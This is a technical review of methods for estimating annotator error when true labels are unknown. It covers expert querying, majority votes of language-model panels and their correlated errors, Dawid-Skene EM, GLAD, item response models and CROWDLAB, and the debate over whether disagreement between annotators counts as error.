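3. For each expert who hasn't voted on the image, it simulates the possible answers and calculates how much they would reduce the uncertainty about the winning label. It then asks the most informative expert.
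4. It stops when the estimated probability of predicting the wrong winner falls below a chosen threshold.

The tests used runs of 250 images. Two of the datasets had real, identifiable experts. The table shows the average number of votes per image that each method needed to predict the winning label without error.

| Images | Experts | New method | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, normal or abnormal | 5 radiologists | 2.55 | 3.16 |
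| Colon tissue, four labels | 3 pathologists | 1.58 | 1.82 |

The new method saved almost half of the votes on both datasets compared with asking everyone. The other two datasets, CIFAR-10H and the similar ImageNet-16H, don't identify their annotators, so Kelly and colleagues combined several people's labels into three artificial experts, each weak on a different label. The new method again reached zero error, but neither of the two methods they compared it with did.

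"Zero error" here means perfect agreement with the experts' majority, which Kelly and colleagues explicitly treat as the truth. The radiologists' accuracies of 83% to 94% were measured against the same standard, so they include own-vote bias. One competing method never reached zero error, even after consulting every expert, because it sometimes sided with a dissenter against the majority. Kelly and colleagues count this as a mistake whether or not the dissenter was right.

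The correlations that let the method use fewer votes also make the majority less reliable. If all five radiologists tend to overlook the same kind of fracture, their votes on it are easy to predict, and the method will give the same wrong label with high confidence after asking only one or two of them.

### Panels of language models

Language models are much cheaper than people, so a panel of them can label far more cases. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz propose using the majority label of 10 to 15 models where human labels are unavailable. They recommend choosing models from different developers to reduce shared errors, and checking how well the models agree. They present the majority label as an approximation to the truth and warn that agreement doesn't prove the labels are valid.

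The protocol was tested with eleven models on 1,000 texts from each of four collections that already had human labels. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Agreement | Majority of 11 | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 0.90 | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.91 | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| Type of thing an encyclopedia entry describes | 0.93 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
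| Purpose of a citation, detailed instructions | 0.68 | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| Purpose of a citation, brief instructions | 0.57 | 74.9% | 76.3% |

The majority vote never beat the best model, though it beat most of the others. This makes it useful when there are no human labels for finding the best model. But the gain is far smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent. On the news stories, the models were right about 86% of the time on average, and the majority vote of eleven independent annotators with that accuracy would be correct on more than 99% of cases.

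The news stories also show how misleading it can be to score annotators against the majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of the eleven by the human labels, but it ranked tenth in agreement with the majority. The model that agreed with the majority most often, Grok 4.1 Fast, was only sixth in accuracy. (Some of the human labels may themselves be wrong.)

Other studies confirm that the independence assumption fails for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted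 for company, which suggests that better models won't solve the problem by themselves.

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 of the sentence pairs that each had 100 human labels. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation with independent votes and the same individual error rates, the figure was about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they still differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their votes were independent.

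The obvious remedies did little in Kohli's tests:

- Choosing models from different families barely helped. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two different developers.
- Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.
- Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy improved the majority's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, even though the weights came from the human labels.

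People disagree about some of those sentence pairs, so a model that departs from the human majority isn't necessarily wrong. But the result was similar on a test with fixed answers, where nine votes were worth 2.0. On that test, the majority was right 92.7% of the time and the best model 95.5%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern with fifteen models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

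## Estimating each annotator's error rate without known answers

The best weights for combining votes depend on how accurate each annotator is. Agreement between annotators can reveal this even if nobody knows any of the correct labels. If their errors are conditionally independent, accurate annotators often agree with each other because they usually give the correct label, while a careless annotator agrees less often with everyone.

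Suppose two labels are equally common, and annotator i is right with probability pᵢ whichever label is correct. Annotators 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Now let cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who guesses. The equation becomes

2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂

and the other two pairs give similar equations. Multiplying the two that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only c₁:

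c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of tweets, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. Then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and Ana's error rate is 10%. Ben's c is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and Cleo's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so their error rates are 20% and 30%. Scoring all three against their own majority vote would instead give error rates of 11%, 15% and 23%.

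The calculation needs many shared cases. With 100 tweets, the agreement rate between Ben and Cleo has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the measured rate were 56% instead of 62%, the formula would give Ana an impossible accuracy of 107%.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The formula above still works if one label is more common, but it fails if people recognise one label better than the other. Each annotator then needs a full confusion matrix. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these matrices for errors in patient records when the true answers are missing. Their model has two sets of unknowns:

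- πₖ is the frequency of correct label k.
- θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j reports label l when the correct label is k.

Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates the correct labels and each annotator's confusion matrix together. It starts from a guess, then alternates between using the matrices to work out the probable labels and using those labels to estimate each annotator's mistakes.

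The expectation step estimates the labels. Writing lᵢⱼ for annotator j's label on case i, the probability that the correct label of case i is k is

μᵢ(k) = πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, lᵢⱼ) / (the same product summed over all possible labels)

The maximization step estimates the annotators, counting each case as partly one label and partly another:

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of μᵢ(k) over cases that j labelled l) / (sum of μᵢ(k) over all cases that j labelled)

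and πₖ is the average of μᵢ(k) over all cases. No round ever makes the observed votes less probable under the model, so the estimates settle down, although possibly at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, start from the vote shares. Here is one round on five invented tweets, where O means offensive and N not offensive:

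| Tweet | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Starting probability of O | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | O | O | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | O | O | N | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | N | N | N | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | N | N | O | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | O | N | N | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The starting probabilities add up to 7/3, so the estimated frequency of offensive tweets is (7/3)/5 = 7/15. Cleo said O on tweets 1 and 4, whose probabilities add up to 4/3, so her estimated accuracy on offensive tweets is (4/3)/(7/3) = 4/7. The same method gives all the other rates:

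| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on offensive tweets | 6/7 | 5/7 | 4/7 |
| Accuracy on other tweets | 5/8 | 7/8 | 6/8 |

The expectation step then updates each tweet. On tweet 4, Ana and Ben said N and Cleo said O:

- If it is offensive: 7/15 × 1/7 × 2/7 × 4/7 = 0.011
- If it is not: 8/15 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 2/8 = 0.073

The probability that tweet 4 is offensive is therefore 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.073) = 0.13. Tweets 4 and 5 both split two to one against "offensive" and started at 0.33, but they now differ because Ana's vote for N is stronger evidence than Cleo's, while their votes for O count equally. More rounds make all five labels practically certain and bring Ben's estimated error rate down to zero. Five tweets are far too few to justify either result, since the model has seven unknowns and only 15 votes to fit.

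### Labels already given and labels still to come

The model's output gives two estimates of human error. The first is the probability that a label an annotator has already given is wrong, which is 1 − μᵢ(lᵢⱼ). Cleo called tweet 4 offensive, and after one round her label is wrong with probability 0.87, while Ana's and Ben's labels on that tweet are each wrong with probability 0.13. The panel's average is 0.38, slightly higher than the dissenting share of 0.33 because it allows for the majority being wrong.

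The other question is how likely a named person is to err on a case they haven't labelled yet, which is what a deferral system needs to know. That probability is

Σₖ P(correct label is k) × (1 − θⱼ(k, k))

For a new tweet with no votes, each label's probability is its frequency. With the rates in the table, Cleo's expected error is 7/15 × 3/7 + 8/15 × 2/8 = 33%. If Ana and Ben have both called the tweet offensive, it probably is, and Cleo's expected error rises to 41% because she is worse at recognising offensive tweets than harmless ones. If they have both called it harmless, her expected error falls to 26%.

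Her expected error always stays between 25% and 43%, whatever the tweet, because the basic model allows a person's error rate to vary by label but not between cases with the same label. Suppose 51 people label two photographs of cats. On one they all say "cat", and on the other 20 of them say "dog". The model will calculate a probability close to 1 that both are cats. Each person's estimated chance of error will then be the same on both photographs, with the 20 mistakes attributed to chance. Raykar and colleagues make the same assumption about radiologists but concede that it isn't entirely true, since some radiologists are better at finding certain kinds of lesion.

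### Adding the difficulty of the case

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives every annotator an ability α and every case an ease β, which is positive. As Goh and colleagues set it out, the probability of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Someone with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on a case with an ease of 1.5, and 60% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2. As cases get harder, this probability of being right falls toward one half but never below it. GLAD therefore cannot represent a tweet that most competent people misread, such as the joke about curiosity that annotators apparently took for hate speech.

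Models from educational testing, known as item response models, can represent such cases. In the simplest one, the probability of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

On a case of difficulty 1, a person of ability 2 is right 73% of the time and a person of ability 0 is right 27% of the time. If the most able annotators all disagree with everyone else, the model can give the minority label a higher probability than the majority label. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds case difficulty to the Dawid-Skene approach. It also models how well each case separates good annotators from poor ones, and how easy the correct label is to guess.

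Difficulty is hard to estimate from a few votes. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted item response models to six datasets twice, once with the correct labels and once without. The two sets of estimates for annotators' abilities were closely correlated on every dataset except CIFAR10N, which has three labels per photograph. The estimates of case difficulty matched less well and less consistently, although difficulty matters most for error on individual cases. A case with no votes gets an average difficulty unless its content indicates otherwise.

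### Using the content of the case

Raykar and colleagues replace the overall label frequency π with a classifier's prediction for each case. In each round of EM, they combine this prediction with the votes to estimate the label, then retrain the classifier on the new estimates. A scan that looks malignant to the classifier therefore needs less support from the radiologists to be labeled malignant. The model still assigns each radiologist one error rate for malignant lesions and one for benign ones, so it uses the content of the scan to estimate the correct label but not to estimate which malignant lesions people tend to miss.

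They tested this on lesions whose true status was known from biopsies. The figures are AUCs for the estimated labels:

| Data | Majority vote | Raykar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2 simulated experts and 3 novices | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| Mammograms, 1 simulated expert and 7 novices | 0.872 | 0.967 |
| Breast MRI, 4 real radiologists | 0.937 | 0.944 |

The simulated radiologists made mistakes exactly as the model assumes. With real radiologists, on only 75 lesions, the gain in the labels almost disappeared. The classifier trained in the same process did benefit, with an AUC of 0.879 against 0.828 for one trained on majority labels.

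Tanno and colleagues took a related approach in 2019. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) describes their method as training a model on the noisy labels with an added penalty based on the annotators' estimated accuracies. Suppose every annotator mislabels 20% of tweets at random. One network could give each correct label a probability of 0.8 and treat the annotators as perfect. Another could give each correct label a probability of 1 and treat the annotators as wrong 20% of the time. Both predict the votes equally well, but the penalty favours the second, which is correct in this example.

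CROWDLAB, the method of Goh and colleagues, is simpler and needs no repeated rounds. It takes a classifier that somebody has already trained and averages its predicted probabilities with the votes. Each vote counts as a probability P for the chosen label, where P is the average rate of agreement with the majority, and the remainder is spread over the other labels. An annotator's weight is

1 − (1 − agreement with other annotators) / (1 − accuracy of always choosing the most common label)

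The classifier's weight uses the same formula, with the classifier's agreement with the majority in place of the annotator's. The result is then multiplied by the square root of the average number of votes per case.

For example, suppose that always choosing the most common label would be right 60% of the time, and that Ana, Ben and Cleo agree with other annotators 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their weights are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With three votes per case, a classifier that matches the majority on 90% of cases has a weight of 0.75 × √3 ≈ 1.3. Now suppose P is 0.85, Ana calls a tweet offensive, Ben and Cleo disagree, and the classifier gives "offensive" a probability of 0.9. The weighted average for "offensive" is 0.69, so CROWDLAB labels the tweet offensive even though most of the annotators voted against it.

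Goh and colleagues, who work for the company that publishes the tool, tested it on three versions of CIFAR-10H. They ranked the photographs by how likely the consensus label was to be wrong and checked the 100 most suspect. The table shows the *lift*, which is the number of wrong labels among those 100 divided by the number expected in a random sample of 100.

| Ranking method | Mostly weak annotators | One to five votes each | About 50 votes each |
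|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the label | 6.3 | 7.6 | 43.4 |
| Dawid-Skene | 14.6 | 20.1 | 39.7 |
| GLAD | 15.9 | 27.1 | 47.4 |
| Classifier alone | 21.9 | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| CROWDLAB | 20.9 | 32.0 | 48.7 |

When a case has few votes, the vote share is a poor guide to error because every unanimous or single-vote label has the same share, 100%. With 50 votes, it does better than Dawid-Skene and more than twice as well as the classifier.

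CROWDLAB's lead over GLAD is less clear than the table suggests, because lift depends on how many of the rated labels were wrong. The paper says that every method rated the same majority labels, but its figures give whole numbers of photographs only if the labels differed. In the first column, about 4.0% of the labels must have been wrong for CROWDLAB and about 5.5% for GLAD. GLAD's top 100 then contained 87 wrong labels and CROWDLAB's 83, compared with 25 for the vote share. The methods probably rated different consensus labels, which would fit the paper's report that CROWDLAB's own labels were usually the most accurate.

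Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability contributed little to these results. A version of CROWDLAB that weighted all annotators equally had the same lift of 20.9 in the first column. CROWDLAB estimates whether existing labels are wrong and how good each annotator is overall, but it doesn't predict a person's error on a particular new case.

### When the votes fit more than one answer

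The formula for three annotators gives c₁², so c₁ could be either 0.8 or −0.8. If it were −0.8, Ana, Ben and Cleo would be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, but their rates of agreement with each other would be the same. The Dawid-Skene model has the same ambiguity. Swapping "offensive" and "not offensive" as the correct labels throughout, along with the matching rows of every confusion matrix, leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. With four labels, there are 24 equivalent solutions.

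Starting EM from the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which most annotators are right more often than not. Known answers provide a more direct way to match solutions to the right labels. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used about five known cases per label for this.

Two annotators are too few even without this ambiguity. With two possible labels, their votes form four combinations. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to one, so only three are independent. The model has five unknowns: the frequency of one label, and each annotator's accuracy on each label. Three annotators give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough if every annotator does better than guessing.

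The same three people don't have to label everything. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, use only how often each pair of annotators gives each pair of labels:

P(annotator 1 says l, annotator 2 says m) = Σₖ πₖ × θ₁(k, l) × θ₂(k, m)

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that tables of how often two annotators give each combination of labels are enough to recover a person's confusion matrix if, for every label, that person shares cases with someone who almost never uses the label wrongly. Estimating these frequencies takes fewer shared cases for pairs of annotators than for trios. They suggest distributing the work so that every pair shares some cases.

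Sparse data make error rates hard to estimate even when the model has a unique solution in principle. One dataset that Paun and colleagues analysed comes from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide what a phrase in a text refers to. There are four labels, so each player's confusion matrix has 12 unknowns, but half of the players labelled 13 phrases or fewer.

One remedy is to pull each person's matrix towards the group average, much as shrinkage does for cases. On three smaller datasets, this predicted held-out votes about as well as the basic model or better. On Phrase Detectives, it lowered the accuracy of the inferred labels from 94% to 89%. Paun and colleagues attribute the drop to the mix of players. A few were excellent and many were much weaker, so the group average described neither.

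### When annotators share mistakes

Suppose Ana is 90% accurate, and Ben and Cleo are each 80% accurate but always give the same answer because they learned the task from the same person. If Ana's errors are independent of theirs, she agrees with each of them 74% of the time, and they agree with each other 100% of the time. The formula then gives

c₁² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.23

which makes Ana 74% accurate and Ben and Cleo perfect. The best annotator now looks like the worst.

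A fourth annotator can reveal this. Four annotators have six pairwise agreement rates but only four accuracies to estimate, so an analyst can check whether different trios give the same answers. The check fails if all annotators share the mistakes equally. Suppose they all misread the same 10% of tweets and err independently on 10% of the rest. Their true error rate is 19%, and every pair agrees 83.8% of the time. The formula gives everyone an error rate of 9%, whichever trio the analyst picks. Adding annotators or tweets would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

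### What a few trusted labels add

If the correct labels of some cases are known, EM can hold their probabilities at 0 or 1 and estimate the rest as usual. Trusted labels can also reveal mistakes that annotators share. In the last example, each annotator would be wrong on about 19 of 100 randomly chosen tweets with trusted labels, but the model predicts nine. That gap is more than three standard errors. Ten such tweets would usually be too few to detect it.

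Often there is no overlap between annotators at all, because each tax return goes to one auditor and each patient to one doctor. Agreement rates don't exist in such data. Dong and colleagues designed a method for this situation, which uses a few trusted labels per worker:

1. Train a separate model on each worker's past decisions.
2. Score each worker by how often their decisions match what the models predict, giving more weight to confident predictions. This score ranks workers but is not an accuracy.
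3. Pool the trusted cases and create artificial workers by reversing a set share of the correct labels, so that their accuracy is known exactly.
4. Score the artificial workers in the same way, and fit a line that converts scores into accuracies.
5. Use the line to estimate the real workers' accuracies.
6. Compare the expected error of this estimate with that of simply counting each worker's correct decisions on trusted cases. Use the better one, or a weighted average if neither is clearly better.

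The researchers paid 40 people to judge whether product reviews were positive, with 200 different reviews for each person. They also simulated 20 workers, who were 61% to 80% accurate, on tax audits, film reviews and spam. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the estimated and true accuracies, with the results for simple counting in brackets.

| Trusted labels per worker | Real workers | Tax audits | Film reviews | Spam |
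|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 (9.6) | 4.1 (14.2) | 2.3 (13.2) | 1.6 (13.3) |
| 20 | 3.8 (4.6) | 3.6 (7.8) | 1.6 (7.6) | 1.5 (7.8) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2.7) | 4.3 (4.7) | 1.3 (5.0) | 1.4 (4.4) |
| 100 | 1.5 (1.5) | 3.4 (3.4) | 1.5 (3.5) | 1.4 (2.7) |

Five trusted labels per worker are almost useless for estimating error rates by counting each worker's mistakes, but they are much more useful when pooled across workers. For the real workers, the gain was smaller and had disappeared by 50 labels each. When there were few trusted labels, a much simpler method did almost as well. Training one model on the 200 pooled trusted reviews and comparing each worker's labels with its predictions gave an average error of 6.2 points, against 6.0 for the full method.

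The artificial workers make mistakes at random, but real workers probably make more mistakes on difficult cases. The models tend to be less confident on those cases, so disagreements there lower a real worker's estimated accuracy less, and the method may overestimate it. The method also produces only one accuracy per worker, so it doesn't show which cases the worker gets wrong.

### When simple voting does as well

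These models are often only slightly better than majority voting at finding the correct labels. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared nine existing methods with majority voting on 19 datasets with three to 39 votes per case. Majority voting was right on 82.0% of cases on average, Dawid-Skene on 83.1% and GLAD on 83.0%. Only GLAD's advantage was consistent enough across datasets to be statistically significant at the 5% level, but GLAD took more than three hours on the largest dataset, where voting took 3.5 seconds. Confusion matrices helped on pictures of faces and birds, where annotators' accuracy differed a lot between labels. They did less well where annotators had labelled too few cases or some labels were rare.

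Wullschleger and colleagues similarly found that item response models gave the best labels on four of their six datasets, but by small margins.

Paun and colleagues also checked the estimates of each annotator's accuracy. The last two columns below show the correlation between estimated and true accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Correct labels, majority vote | Correct labels, Dawid-Skene | Annotators, majority vote | Annotators, Dawid-Skene |
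|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a word | 99% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Order of two events | 94% | 94% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90% | 92% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Phrase Detectives | 88% | 94% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the sentence task, the labels improved by only two percentage points, but the estimates of each annotator's reliability improved much more. A project that needs individual error rates may benefit from the model even if its labels hardly change.

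Some Phrase Detectives players admitted to spamming the game. One of them labelled nearly every phrase as referring to something new. Since that is the most common label, spammers of this kind can have respectable accuracy. But they can be identified from their confusion matrices, which show that they give the same answer whatever the correct label is. The Dawid-Skene model gives such votes no weight, whereas a majority vote counts them in full.

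The Dawid-Skene model can also do worse than majority voting. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes annotators who are experts on only one type of case. Dawid-Skene gives these annotators most of the weight on every case, so it mislabels cases outside their expertise. Majority voting does better in this situation, but it fails when there are a few experts among many spammers, which is where Dawid-Skene does best.

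## When disagreement is not error

Dawid-Skene, GLAD and the item response models are built on the assumption that each case has one correct label, so whenever two annotators disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But a vote can also split because the evidence doesn't determine the answer, or because people apply different standards. What "human error" means depends on which of these has happened.

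The simplest explanation for disagreement is a slip. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In one pair, the first sentence described people who made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, and the second said that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators called this a contradiction. One of them also chose "follows", explaining that the speaker does not understand, although neither sentence has a speaker. At least a month later, the same person rejected that label. This was human error in the ordinary sense, and more care would have prevented it.

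Care can't prevent errors when the evidence is insufficient. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) points out that somebody who sets out to write a 7 may produce a shape that most people read as a 1. If we take the writer's intention as the correct label, human error is still well defined, but some of it is unavoidable. Suppose 30% of digits with exactly this shape are 7s and the rest are 1s. The best a reader can do is answer "1" every time and be wrong on 30% of them. The paper also uses images that a computer made by blending two digits. Nobody intended either digit, so these images have no correct label and there is no error to measure.

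People can also understand a case fully and apply different standards to it. In an invented example from Chew and colleagues, one person always finds the sentence "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. We need to choose a standard, such as a platform's written policy or the annotator's own considered view, before we can call either of them wrong.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposes the term *human label variation* for differences between labels that have a plausible reason, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right. On this account, it makes sense to assume a single correct answer to, for example, whether a picture contains a bird, but often not to whether a comment is toxic.

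### Asking annotators to check their own labels

A four-to-one split can come from error or from valid disagreement, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore had annotators label 500 sentence pairs, allowing more than one label per pair, and write a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation for it.

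By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels on the sentence pairs (15%) were errors. Without them, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, and agreement rose only from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha. Slips therefore explain some of the variation, but a lot of it remains when people have had a chance to reconsider. (All the pairs had split earlier annotators, so ordinary data would show less variation.)

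The same data show how well dissent indicates error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few annotators had chosen them. Of the top 100, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. An unpopular label is much more likely to be an error, but in most of the top 100 cases someone still stood by the label.

An annotator's own verdict on a label isn't conclusive either. In one pair, annotators had to decide whether newspaper inserts that might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" each were consistent with a price of up to $5. One annotator called it a contradiction and later rejected that label, but two of the other three thought the explanation for it made sense. Peers were usually stricter than the annotators themselves, and if they had decided which labels were errors, the total would have been 236 instead of 129.

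### One shared truth or individual truths

Chew and colleagues used these data to test their framework for labelling error. In the version with one shared truth, the probability that annotator i labels case j correctly on occasion t is

Φ(μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ)

where μⱼ represents the true label, βⱼ the difficulty of the case, ρᵢ the annotator's stable tendencies and σᵢⱼₜ a passing lapse. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. Since μⱼ and βⱼ both depend only on the case, the labels can't separate them, and the fitted model has a single term for each case.

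The other version gives each annotator an individual truth:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

δᵢⱼ is the gap between annotator i's considered view of case j and the shared view. An annotator makes an error only when their label differs from their own considered view. For "You're being ridiculous", both annotators therefore have an error rate of zero, whereas under a shared truth one of them is wrong every time.

To test the shared version, Chew and colleagues treated the label with the most approving judgements as the truth. For the individual version, they counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. The percentages below are for a typical annotator, and "ambiguous" means annotators had accepted more than one label for the pair.

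| | Error against the consensus | Error against one's own later view |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between cases (standard deviation) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Spread between annotators (standard deviation) | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Error on unambiguous pairs | about 6% | about 8% |
| Error on ambiguous pairs | about 35% | about 6% |

Whether error seems to come from the cases or from the people depends on what counts as error. This is partly a matter of definition, because when two labels are acceptable and the consensus picks one, everybody who chose the other counts as wrong. The individual measure has a different weakness. It also reflects how willing people are to admit mistakes, so an annotator who never rejects their own labels gets a perfect score. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, and one a standard deviation above that rejected about 21%.

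The test provides little evidence about momentary lapses. Its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which takes the explanation into account, so the variation between them doesn't show how often a person would change their answer.

Chew and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for choosing between the two versions. It models the probability that one annotator, acting as judge, approves another's label, and separates four sources of variation. If people share one truth, most of the variation should come from the cases, because everyone struggles with the same ones. If truths are individual, more should come from the annotators who gave the labels and from particular pairs of people who consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning.

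In the VariErr data, the typical approval rate was 91%. The last column shows how far it falls when one source is a standard deviation less favourable than average.

| Source of variation | Variance | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of the judge | 1.16 | 76% |
| Case | 0.94 | 78% |
| Pairing of author and judge | 0.23 | 86% |
| Author of the label | 0.02 | 89% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better. Their rule doesn't clearly support this, since there is less variation between authors and between pairings than between cases. The largest source of variation is the judges' strictness, which could reflect different views of the sentences or just how much each judge demands of an explanation. There were also only four annotators, and in four of the 16 pairings a person judged their own labels, so leniency towards oneself could look like a shared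 interpretation. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to give mixed evidence like this. They also warn that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

The diagnostic is still useful for deciding what to do next. If the disagreement comes mostly from the cases, it makes sense to clarify the instructions and combine the votes. If it comes mostly from the annotators, or from particular pairings of annotator and case, combining the votes discards information about who holds which view.

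### Whether to keep the votes or settle them

When two readings of a sentence are both reasonable, even a large majority for one does not make the other wrong. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, go further, claiming that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and closely tied to agreement. They propose replacing the single correct label with *crowd truth*, the range of reasonable interpretations found among many annotators. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, similarly call it a fallacy to treat disagreement as technical noise.

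A more practical argument is that majority voting can create inconsistency. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but are labeled by different panels. One panel finds the phrase offensive and the other doesn't, so the sentences get opposite labels. Suppose 40% of a pool of annotators always find a certain phrase offensive and the rest never do. Majority votes from random panels of three will then label about 35% of the sentences containing it as offensive. This adds noise to a model's training data even though every annotator was consistent.

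Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead trained a model with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator, then took the majority of the predicted answers. On seven tasks, covering hate speech and six emotions, this matched or beat training on majority labels. Disagreement among the predicted answers also tracked real disagreement between annotators better than the usual measures of model uncertainty did, which could help identify cases that need manual review.

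Plank argues against discarding disputed cases, because doing so wastes data and can make models worse. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) notes that small panels also lose information. If a fifth of the annotators in the pool hold a different view, about half of three-person panels will include none of them.

The main reply is that many tasks end in one decision, such as whether to remove a post or refer a patient. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of votes measures how well it matches people, not how good its decisions are. Suppose 60% of annotators would remove a post. A model that gives "remove" a probability of 49% is closer to the votes than one that gives it 90%, but only the second would make the decision most annotators want.

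Some dissent is also plain error. A vote distribution that includes the slip about the Jesuits describes the reasonable readings less accurately than one without it. Plank accepts that separating errors from meaningful variation is an unsolved problem. The claim that truth is tied to agreement is also hard to maintain where something other than opinion settles the question. For example, retinal specialists agreed in flagging about half of the eyes without swelling, and they were still wrong about those eyes.

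These positions differ more on what to call correct than on what to store. A majority can be calculated later from the individual votes, so storing only the majority label loses information. Calling the dissenters wrong requires a reason beyond the vote itself, such as a measurement, a policy, or evidence that they would change their minds on reflection.

### Error as distance from the prevailing view

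Without such a reason, a loss computed against the majority label measures how far a person's answer is from the prevailing view. Treating that loss as error counts people as wrong for being in the minority, and the size of their estimated error depends on who else was recruited.

Suppose again that some people always find a phrase offensive and the others never do. Five people drawn at random label each tweet that contains it, and we score each person's label against the majority vote of those five.

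| Share of the pool that finds it offensive | Apparent error of those who do | Apparent error of those who don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 3% | 19% |
| 40% | 48% | 18% | 30% |
| 60% | 18% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 3% | 82% | 19% |

The same person's apparent error falls from 82% to 3% in this table because the recruiter found them different colleagues, even though nobody slips or changes their mind. A project could also lower its measured human error just by recruiting people who think alike.

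Real annotator pools differ in this way. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite research in which people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently than graduate students did. Such people are scarce on crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote there would usually go against them. The same paper also cites evidence that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowd workers about hate speech.

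Quality checks can narrow the pool of annotators further. Test questions like those in *Agreeing to Disagree* remove careless workers, but they could also remove careful workers who apply a different standard.

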